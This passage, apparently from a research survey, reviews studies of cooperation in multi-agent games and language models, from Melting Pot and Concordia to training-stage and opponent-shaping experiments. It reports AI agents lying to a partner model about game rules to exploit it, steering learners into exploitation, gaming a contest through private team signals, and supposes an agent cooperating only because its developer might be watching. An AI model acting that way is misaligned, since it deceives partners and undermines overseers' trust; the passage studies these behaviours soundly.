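Many of the agents described so far cooperated with copies of themselves or with partners from the same training run. They can score well in these games even if they rely on signals that no other agents understand, or cooperate with everyone because they have never met a defector.

### Private conventions

Arbitrary signals arise even when players have no conflict of interest. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn its value, which is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. When two agents from separate training runs play together, they have usually settled on different levers, so they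 match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called Other-Play, which randomly shuffles the labels of equivalent levers for each agent during training. Only the 0.9 lever stays recognisable, so the agents learn to choose it, which they would never do under ordinary self-play. They then earn 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

Researchers mostly study this problem in Hanabi, a card game in which players build shared stacks and see everyone's cards except their own. A hint names a colour or a number in a partner's hand. Agents that train together find other uses for hints. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), an agent hints "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. The Other-Play algorithm removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. In the three-player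 game, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 24.0 out of 25 with copies of themselves, 17.4 with agents from other runs of the same algorithm, and 12.2 in teams with a program that imitates human players.

### Cooperators that have never met a defector

Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player each earn 30 points when paired with a copy of themselves. The difference between the two strategies shows up with other partners. The table gives the total for the strategy at the head of each column.

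| Partner | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Defector | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 30 |
| Average, equal numbers of each | 20 | 24.7 | 23 |
| Average, 60% tit-for-tat, 20% each of the others | 24 | 20.4 | 25.8 |

The defector scores highest when the three kinds of partner are equally common and lowest when most partners play tit-for-tat. The choice of test partners therefore affects which agent wins. The unconditional cooperator never beats tit-for-tat, because their scores differ only against defectors, where tit-for-tat earns 9 points more. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) counts an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative.

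### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong.

- Collective return is the sum of all players' rewards. In the table it is 60 for two cooperators, 50 when a defector exploits a cooperator, and 20 for two defectors.
- Cross-play return is an agent's average reward with partners that trained separately.
- Exploitability is what an agent loses to an opponent trained against it. The researcher freezes the agent, trains a new learner to earn as much as possible from it, and compares the frozen agent's return with its return in self-play. Over ten rounds, the unconditional cooperator loses all 30 points. Tit-for-tat loses 3, because the best an exploiter can do is defect in the last round. The defector loses nothing.
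- Equality shows how evenly the players share the rewards. For m players with returns rᵢ, none of them negative, a common formula is 1 − ΣΣ|rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2m Σrᵢ), where the double sum runs over all pairs in both orders. It equals 1 when everyone earns the same and 1/m when one player gets everything.

Agents that always defect score perfectly on exploitability and equality, so neither measure is very useful without the returns. A low loss to an exploiter is also weak evidence if the exploiter was poorly trained, since a better learner might have found a weakness. The DUOS tournament ranked methods by cross-play return and reported exploitability separately, as the exploiter's gain.

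### How Melting Pot tests agents

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, made unfamiliar partners the standard test for learning agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. A test proceeds as follows:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on a game, by any method and for as long as they like.
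2. The suite's designers separately train background agents, using special rewards to produce particular behaviours. In Cleanup, for example, one background agent cleans the river only while others are cleaning. The agents under test never meet the background agents during training.
3. The designers combine the two groups in a test scenario, in which the tested agents no longer learn. If the tested agents are in the majority, the scenario shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. If they are in the minority, it shows whether they can fit in with other agents' customs.
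4. The score is the average return of the tested agents alone. It usually runs from 0, for an agent that acts at random, to 1, for an agent trained directly on that scenario.

In another kind of scenario, every player is a copy of the same agent. This exposes groups that depend on a fixed division of labour, in which each member does well only if someone else does the other job.

The first results covered 21 games and three learning algorithms. Each algorithm had a selfish version and, except in games of pure conflict, a version trained on the group's shared reward. Overall, the agents trained on shared reward scored lower than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the shared-reward versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions in self-play, but scored closer to the random agent among strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned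 only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Cleanup was the exception, because only agents trained on shared reward did clearly better than random in that game.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) described an expanded suite of more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. They kept the tested agents' own return as the main score because collective return doesn't work for every game. In a game of pure conflict, for example, it is always zero. They proposed the background agents' return and equality as secondary measures.

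### A contest won by recognising teammates

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 in which the choice of score mattered. The contest attracted over 600 participants and used four games, including Cleanup and an eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios they had not seen, and eight teams beat the best earlier algorithm.

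The winning entry used rules that its programmers wrote separately for each game, with no learning. Some of these rules let its agents recognise one another. In Territory, where players claim walls for reward and can eliminate rivals, the agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They identified any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as a background agent and targeted it. Cross-play should penalise private signals like this, but the signal was an advantage here because several agents from one team often played together. Videos of the contest show two teammates eliminating the only background agent and then sharing its territory peacefully. In a Cleanup scenario, agents lined up to identify their teammates, got a reciprocating background agent to start cleaning, and then only ate apples.

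Teams with high returns often left the background agents with low ones. Trivedi and colleagues had not expected entrants to exploit the distinction between tested and background agents. They concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have discouraged this, and that ranking teams game by game would have stopped any team from winning by doing well in only a few games.

### What SocialJax adds

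SocialJax (Guo and colleagues, ICLR 2026) is a suite of nine environments derived mainly from Melting Pot. Training is at least 50 times faster on the same hardware, so a billion steps of the Coin Game take about three hours instead of 150 or more. The suite also measures a cooperative behaviour directly in each environment, for example by counting the river cells cleaned or the apples left standing.

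These counts do not show whether the cooperative acts were useful, so they do not always track the return. In the open version of Harvest, agents trained on shared reward left about 24 apples standing and earned 420. Agents trained to want others to have all the reward left 38 standing but earned only 255, because they did not pick apples that nobody else took. In Cleanup, agents trained on fully shared reward earned 970, while agents that gave a co-player's reward half the weight of their own earned 1,780, though both cleaned about the same amount.

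Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on shared reward with agents trained on their own reward. In open Harvest, a single selfish agent ruined the returns of the rest, because it picked the last apple in each patch while the others left more for it. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do the same damage. How well cooperation holds up with an unfamiliar partner therefore depends on the environment as well as on the agents.

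### The Concordia contest

The organisers of the Melting Pot contest followed it in 2024 with one for language-model agents, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a program that simulates social situations in text. Agents write what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. There were five kinds of situation:

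- a reality show built from the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt;
- friends choosing a pub, each with a favourite;
- merchants haggling over fruit;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

The 197 participants made 878 submissions, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed only on the code around it, which could, for example, add memory or calculations. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with other co-players.

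The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Agents scored close to 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent that the organisers call rational. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents to those scenarios.

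The ranking also changed when the partners did. In a final round, five leading entries and the baseline played one another. The entry that had ranked first against the organisers' co-players came last of the six by Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head results, and fourth by three other ranking methods. The winner of this round had previously ranked fourth. These results all come from one small model from 2024, which Smith and colleagues note sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about what stronger models can do.

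### Experiments with human partners

People are the unfamiliar partners that matter most in practice, and an agent's scores with other AI agents do not reliably predict how well it works with people. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) review the earlier experiments. Agents trained in self-play failed with people in a cooking game based on Overcooked. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did, although Hu and colleagues called that result preliminary. In another Hanabi study, people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, even though the two scored about the same.

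Fukushima and colleagues use their own measure of whether a partner's choices convey more than the hints literally state. Before a player plays each card, they calculate the probability that it will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then subtract the actual failure rate. A positive gap indicates that the partner's choices conveyed information beyond the words, but its size does not show how much. The gap was 26 percentage points for pairs of people and about zero for pairs of simple rule-based programs.

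They also analysed 2,040 recorded games between people and three programs. Judged by the hints alone, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, whichever program they played with. Their plays actually failed 14% of the time with the best program and 34% with one that did not consider what its hints would suggest. Two enthusiasts made over half of the human plays, but the difference also appeared when the same people played with different programs.

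*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that such experiments are expensive, so researchers increasingly use programs that imitate human play. Hanabi and the cooking game reward both partners equally, so they test whether an agent and a person can understand each other, but not whether the agent will cooperate when it could gain by exploiting the person.

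### Cooperativeness or general competence

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the Melting Pot contest in *Beyond the high score*, using labels for the social demands of each scenario, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They estimated how well each entry coped with each demand, and how well it did when a demand was absent (its base rate). The top entries stood out for their high base rates, while some low-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues conclude that some leading agents may have succeeded because of general competence.

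Tešić and colleagues' model makes this contrast look sharper than it is. It multiplies seven factors, one for each demand, and uses the base rate wherever a demand is absent. Suppose that one entry has a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.7, and another has 0.85 and 0.9. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, the model predicts 0.7 × 0.95⁶ = 0.51 for the first entry and 0.9 × 0.85⁶ = 0.34 for the second. The second entry does worse even though its estimated reciprocity is higher, because the estimate reflects how it scores relative to its own results elsewhere. Some demands also appeared in only a few scenarios, and the researchers left out entries whose scores the model predicted badly.

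Some evidence suggests that the tests do measure cooperation. Selfish agents failed in Melting Pot's Cleanup, where a group earns nothing unless somebody cleans. The Concordia organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. Agents that a language model rated higher on traits such as fairness and empathy also tended to earn more. But the top Concordia entries differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, which is as useful for exploiting a partner as for reaching a fair agreement.

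A stricter definition of cooperation would help. *Fig* (2026), which presents a tool for eliciting social behaviour from agents in games, counts only coordination with another agent for mutual benefit as cooperation, not ordinary competent play. Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the contest ranked the tested agents only by their own returns. The background agents' returns measure the effect on others. In the original Melting Pot experiments, background agents earned more on average alongside agents trained on shared reward than alongside selfish ones, although the selfish agents scored higher.

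## What training does to cooperation in language models

A language model already has habits when it plays its first game, whereas a small agent usually starts from an arbitrary policy, so any cooperation it shows comes from later training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune this model on example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction training. A third stage usually follows, which favours responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. To play a game, the model reads the rules and earlier moves as text and writes its next move. A training stage can change how the model plays even if it includes no games.

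### The memory curse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested whether models cooperate more when they can read more of the past rounds. They used seven models with downloadable weights, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. In a public goods game, players pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally among everyone. In a trust game, one player invests money with another, the money grows, and the second player may return some of it or keep it all. The instructions put the chance of another round at 99% and told the models to maximise their long-run reward.

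Most models defected when they had no record of earlier rounds. They usually cooperated most when they could read the last few rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the record grew longer. For example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with two visible rounds and in 21% with 80. Cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten combinations.

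Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the defections that retaliation leaves in the record. If each of two players defects by accident in 1% of its moves, a record of two rounds contains an accident about 4% of the time, and a record of 40 rounds about 55% of the time. If the other player retaliates, the record then contains more defections, and a model that tends to continue the pattern in its prompt keeps defecting. When the researchers replaced the record with an invented one of the same length in which everybody had cooperated, much of the cooperation returned, so prompt length cannot be the whole cause.

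One of the models, Mistral-7B, was also fine-tuned on passages of reasoning from the public goods game that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points depending on the game, including in three games absent from the training data. But 98% of the selected passages ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does. Games against a copy of itself would not distinguish this from cooperation that depends on the partner's behavior.

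### Which training stage is responsible

All seven of those models had finished their training, so the experiment could not show where the habit came from. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compared 21 models, three from each of seven families: the base model, a version after instruction training and a version after preference or reward training. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played seven dilemmas with 84 payoff settings in all. Each game lasted 200 rounds, and the copies could read either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

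In the six two-option games, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after instruction training and 10.9 after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in all seven families after both later stages, while five of the seven base models cooperated at least as much with the longer record. The drop grew mostly with instruction training, and the further 2.8 points could be due to chance. In one family, InternLM2, the drop instead shrank with training, from 7.6 points in the base model to less than 3 in the trained versions.

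The trained versions also cooperated less overall. The table gives average cooperation, in per cent, with 40 visible rounds for the five two-option games in which all players have the same choices.

| Game | What cooperating means | Base | After instruction training | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Paying into the shared pool | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common resource | Taking less from a shared stock | 65 | 31 | 23 |
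| Donation | Paying to benefit two others | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Paying for a benefit that one volunteer can secure for all | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | Joining a project that needs enough members | 87 | 76 | 78 |

Less cooperation is not always worse for the group. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers after the first give up points without adding to the group's benefit. In the public goods and donation games, however, every contribution adds to the total, and the trained versions earned fewer points than the base models. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which the table leaves out, the trained versions cooperated more than the base models by making higher claims.

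The base models are a questionable baseline because several of them hardly responded to the game. In the public goods game, the base versions of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 contributed at least 98% of the time at every payoff setting, and the base version of Mistral contributed about 48% of the time. A model that contributes whatever happens cannot become less cooperative as its record grows. After instruction training, the Llama model did respond to the payoff, contributing 51% of the time when each unit returned 0.8 to every player and 26% of the time when it returned 0.4. Liu and colleagues note that two base models, InternLM2 and Qwen3, did react to a longer record. Even so, part of the growing decline may only show that training taught the models to respond to the game.

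Some of these effects don't show up in tests with a single decision. In a one-off public goods game, the versions with preference or reward training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than those with instruction training alone. Over 200 rounds, this advantage disappeared, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma an advantage of 2.7 points became a deficit of 7.3. When a model plays against a copy of itself, becoming slightly less forgiving changes both its own moves and the moves it responds to, so the effect can grow over time.

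### The final-round test

Liu and colleagues used two versions of a prompt to distinguish reacting to the past from planning for the future. Both versions gave the models the same invented records and asked for one decision in round 41. In one version, the researchers told the models that this was the final round. In the other, they told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round and that later rounds would reveal the current move, and asked them to aim for the highest long-run score.

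A player who plans ahead should cooperate more when it expects more rounds. In the common resource game, the prospect of more rounds raised the models' cooperation by 15 percentage points on average, and the effect grew from 6 points in base models to 25 after preference or reward training. In the public goods game, the average effect was close to zero. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the prospect of more rounds lowered claims by 13 points.

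A second test either showed models the records of real public goods games or hid them. In a final round, keeping one's money earns more whatever happened before. Yet showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after instruction training and by 12 after preference or reward training, even when the prompt announced the last round. This looks more like a habit of responding to past behaviour than a calculation about later rounds. However, the averages are uncertain because the model families differed so much, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may have affected contributions.

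Later training can restore cooperation even when that isn't its goal. The researchers followed seven successive versions of one model family, Nemotron-Cascade. In the five games in the table, with 40 visible rounds, cooperation fell to 39% after training on human preferences. It rose to 53% after a stage that rewarded the model for following explicit instructions about its responses, and stayed above 50% through later training in mathematics and programming. The drop in cooperation from a longer record also shrank, but in the six two-option games it remained larger on average than the base model's.

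These results generalize only to a limited extent because the models are small and their training data differ between model families. Each model also played only against itself, so the experiment cannot show how a trained model behaves with an unfamiliar partner.

### Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards

None of those training stages rewarded a model for its score in a dilemma. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues did this with open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, training each in self-play to maximize its own return. In the prisoner's dilemma, they labeled the actions A and B so that the models could not recite what they had read about the game. All the models cooperated enough at first to earn more than the payoff for mutual defection, but after ordinary reinforcement learning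 they all ended at mutual defection.

The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche and colleagues designed to require conversation. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. They privately draw different hands from rock, paper and scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players split the coins in proportion to their proposals. Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round.

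If both players report their hands truthfully and leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand, one earns 100 and the other nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, for an average of 27.5. A player who always asks for everything while its partner plays fairly gains only 2.5 a round on average, because it gets the extra coins when it has the losing hand and they are worth little to it. The partner loses 25. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still learned to take that small gain, reporting their hands honestly and then asking for all the coins.

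### Advantage Alignment in a language model

To avoid this outcome, the researchers turned to Advantage Alignment, the shaping method described earlier, which rewards treating a partner well after the interaction has gone well. It requires an estimate of each move's advantage. For a language model, trainers often sample several answers to the same prompt and subtract the average reward. In a long game every earlier message becomes part of the prompt, so this would require fresh samples at every turn. Piche and colleagues instead play K complete games with the same random seed, which gives all of them the same hands. If G(t, k) is the return from round t onwards in game k, the advantage is

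A(t, k) = G(t, k) − [sum of G(t, m) over the other games m] / (K − 1).

For example, if an agent earns 400 from round 3 onwards in one game, and 350, 300 and 250 in three others with the same hands, its advantage in the first game is 400 minus the average of the other three, or 400 − 300 = 100. Training adds the shaping term to this figure and gives every word the agent wrote in that round the same credit, so its messages and proposals both improve. The agent plays about half of its training games against earlier versions of itself.

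The next table shows what each part contributes to the average reward in self-play. Split No-Comm is a similar game with three kinds of item, publicly known values and no messages.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
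| Without the shaping term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Two permanently greedy players | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Only the shaping term mattered in all three games. Its strength has to be set carefully because an agent can also increase the term by making moves that are bad for both players. Such moves produce two negative advantages, whose product is positive.

For tests with other partners in Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained greedy agents on their own reward and cooperators on the sum of both rewards.

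| First agent, second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The cooperators earned less than the 25 a fair player would get against a greedy one, so they must also have given up coins when they held the winning hand. Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners, but they took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators.

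The researchers then froze one agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible from it. The new agent learned to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. It learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, and began to profit after about 50 training steps. It did so partly by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, which the larger model accepted. The same lie worked on GPT-5 nano in the one run that the researchers could afford.

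Training was less reliable than it looks from the averages. In Trust-and-Split, the agents became permanently greedy in two of eight runs. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed output, though the researchers had reused the same settings without adjusting them for that model. Lee and colleagues had earlier tried to replicate Advantage Alignment and failed. The method still lacks independent confirmation, because Juan Duque, who led the original work on it, is also an author of this paper.

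### One model steering another

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied whether one language model can steer what another learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the earlier shaping methods M-FOS and SHAPER. One model, the independent learner, updates its weights after each of five 20-round episodes. The other, the shaper, updates only after all five, to raise its total reward across them. The shaper's prompt contains the last round and a count of how often each outcome has occurred so far, which it can use to detect changes in its co-player. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model.

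| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the co-player ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected, and earned less than it would have from mutual defection. The shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation rate steady long enough to keep the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it further. This worked against learners that initially cooperated 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Giving an independent learner a summary of past moves did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from how it trained.

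Selfish shaping can also help both players, as it did in the Stag Hunt. Nine out of ten pairs of independent learners settled for hunting hare, whereas the shaper led its co-player to hunt stag in every run. Garcia Segura and colleagues also obtained mutual cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma, but they had changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. That result shows that a shaper can teach cooperation when its designer makes cooperation the most rewarding outcome, but it does not show that the shaper would do so with its original rewards.

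The shaper in the prisoner's dilemma was trained only against independent learners, the same kind of partner that made M-FOS exploitative in the tournament described earlier. Piche and colleagues trained agents with partners that could retaliate, and the agents mostly cooperated. The choice of training partners seems to matter for language models as it does for small networks, though the two studies also differ in method and model.

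### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

A developer can train a model to cooperate, for example with the moral rewards covered in the next section, but other developers may not do the same. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules of the games rather than the models. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. The models played in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. In single-round dilemmas, all except GPT-4o nearly always defected.

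The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In a fuller version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose rule was public.
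- Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts, and voted on them. A good mediator cooperates for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise defects for those who delegated. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting directly. If one player defects directly, the other gets 1 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

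The scores below range from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
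| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, full reputation records, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, so theory does not explain the differences between their results. Mediation and contracts are easier for the models because only one of them has to write a good proposal, and once the group has voted for it, each player has a simple choice. The selection results are encouraging because defectors became less common under every mechanism the simulation applied to. However, the simulation only changed how common each of the six models was and did not train any of them to find weaknesses in the rules.

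Reputation did badly because the models, strangely, cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. A longer record or more information about earlier partners reduced cooperation further. This conflicts with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which messages about donors succeeded. One possible reason for the difference is that a message can contain a judgement, whereas a list of moves leaves each model to infer whether a defection was a punishment. The games and the models also differed.

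Repeating the game gave about the same results whether models saw two, three or four past rounds. This is compatible with the memory curse, since cooperation in that work was usually highest when models saw few past rounds. Nobody has yet tested these newer models with 40 or 80 visible rounds.

### Cooperating with a similar model

Players who expect to decide alike have another reason to cooperate, even in a single round. If a player considering a switch from cooperation to defection believes there is a probability b that its co-player would also switch, then at the usual payoffs it expects 1 × b + 5 × (1 − b) = 5 − 4b from defecting and 3 from cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice if b is at least 1/2. This is the same condition as for grim trigger, with b in place of the discount factor.

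This reasoning is disputed. Under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it should consider what its own choice suggests about a similar player's. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its action causes, and so should defect. The argument for cooperating is stronger for copies of one program than for people. It also resembles the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, in which two Q-learners could escape defection because they shared a table and therefore switched together.

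In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models, most of them from late 2025 or 2026, how similar they were to their co-player on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and hardly ever about the group's welfare. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and treated the other player as an independent decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level.

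A similarity score can support cooperation safely only if it is true, but some models seemed to respond to scores whether or not they were true. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An operator could exploit this by announcing a high score and then defecting. When models judged similarity themselves by reading a co-player's answers and reasoning, they cooperated more consistently, but they also tended to rate other models as very similar to themselves. With more than two players, similarity scores increased cooperation much less.

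### Whether reasoning lowers cooperation

*The Memory Curse* and several other studies suggest that models cooperate less when they reason at length before acting. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason become free-riders in public goods games. When Liu and colleagues stopped models from writing out their reasoning, cooperation often declined more slowly as the record of past play grew.

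Some newer models defect even without reasoning. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected in single-round dilemmas whether its reasoning was on or off, and so did Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model. The researchers suspect that developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models, which would give both kinds of model the same habits. If so, turning off a model's reasoning during play no longer shows how reasoning affects its choices.

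The content of the reasoning also matters. Fine-tuning on forward-looking passages raised Mistral-7B's cooperation. In the similarity experiments, models given more room to reason followed the formal argument more closely, which favours cooperation when the similarity score is high. Under contracts and mediation, models usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. Reasoning seems to bring a model closer to whatever its instructions and the rules reward. In a single round with instructions to maximise its own points, they reward defection, so a model that defects may only be following its instructions.

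Models from different developers behave differently, which complicates any general claim about language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven providers in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, some models defected from the start, while others cooperated until the last round and then defected. Defecting only in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate, is consistent with the first step of backward induction but not the later ones.

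The evidence is also less varied than the number of studies suggests. Emanuel Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer co-wrote *The Memory Curse*, *COOPSHIFT*, *CoopEval* and the similarity study, which share parts of their design. The experiments that trained models on a dilemma's rewards used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The commercial models in these studies were either tested as released or used as fixed targets, so their results cannot show how training on such rewards would change a large model's cooperation.

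## Whether training for cooperation produces a cooperative aim

Training raises a score, and the score depends only on what an agent does. Suppose three agents each play 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, without knowing which round is the last. The first cooperates because it values the partner's payoff, the second because it would lose more points from retaliation than it would gain by defecting, and the third because it has always cooperated in games that look like this one. Each earns 300 points, so training on that score would not favor any of them over the others. An agent's aim here means whatever its choices keep bringing about when the situation changes, whether or not it is a conscious goal.

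### Three aims behind the same behaviour

The table shows what each of these agents would do if one feature of the game changed.

| Change | Values the partner's welfare | Reciprocates because it pays | Follows a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game is about to end | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates, unless its training games had a known end |
| The partner cannot retaliate | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates if the partner otherwise looks familiar |
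| The payoffs change | Picks what now helps the partner, if the cost is not too high | Picks what now earns it most over the whole game | Keeps its old action |
| The partner is a stranger | Cooperates | Cooperates only if they may meet again or others may hear of it | Depends on how much the stranger resembles its training partners |

A single test can miss an agent's concern for its partner or suggest concern that isn't there. In the last round, an agent cooperates with a cooperator only if it gives the partner's payoff more than 2/3 of the weight of its own, the threshold found earlier for reward mixing, so an agent that cares only mildly about its partner looks selfish. An agent may also cooperate in the last round without caring about its partner at all. In the similarity experiments described earlier, most models cooperated in a single round with a co-player they took to be identical,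 though their reasoning hardly ever mentioned the group's welfare. A calculating agent might also cooperate because it suspects that its developer is watching and could retrain it.

Two tests together can distinguish all three aims. In an ordinary last round, the caring agent and the habitual agent choose "cooperate", and the calculating agent chooses "defect". The tester then swaps the payoffs of the two actions but keeps their names, so "defect" now helps the partner. The caring agent switches to "defect". The calculating agent switches to "cooperate", which now gives it the higher payoff, and the habitual agent keeps choosing "cooperate" even though it now hurts the partner.

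### What the tests have found

Small agents trained on their own rewards mostly cooperate only when doing so increases those rewards. The COALA-PG agents that cooperated with each other still extorted independent learners, and the sequence models of Weis and colleagues mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate. Language models trained with Advantage Alignment also did what their training reward favoured, taking more than an equal share from partners that always cooperated.

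Results are less consistent for language models without such training. In the *COOPSHIFT* experiments, the effect of announcing the final round varied between games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests the effect of adding punishment to a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, decide how many to put into a shared pot, and can then pay to penalise one another. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human study used for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in language models of every size tested.

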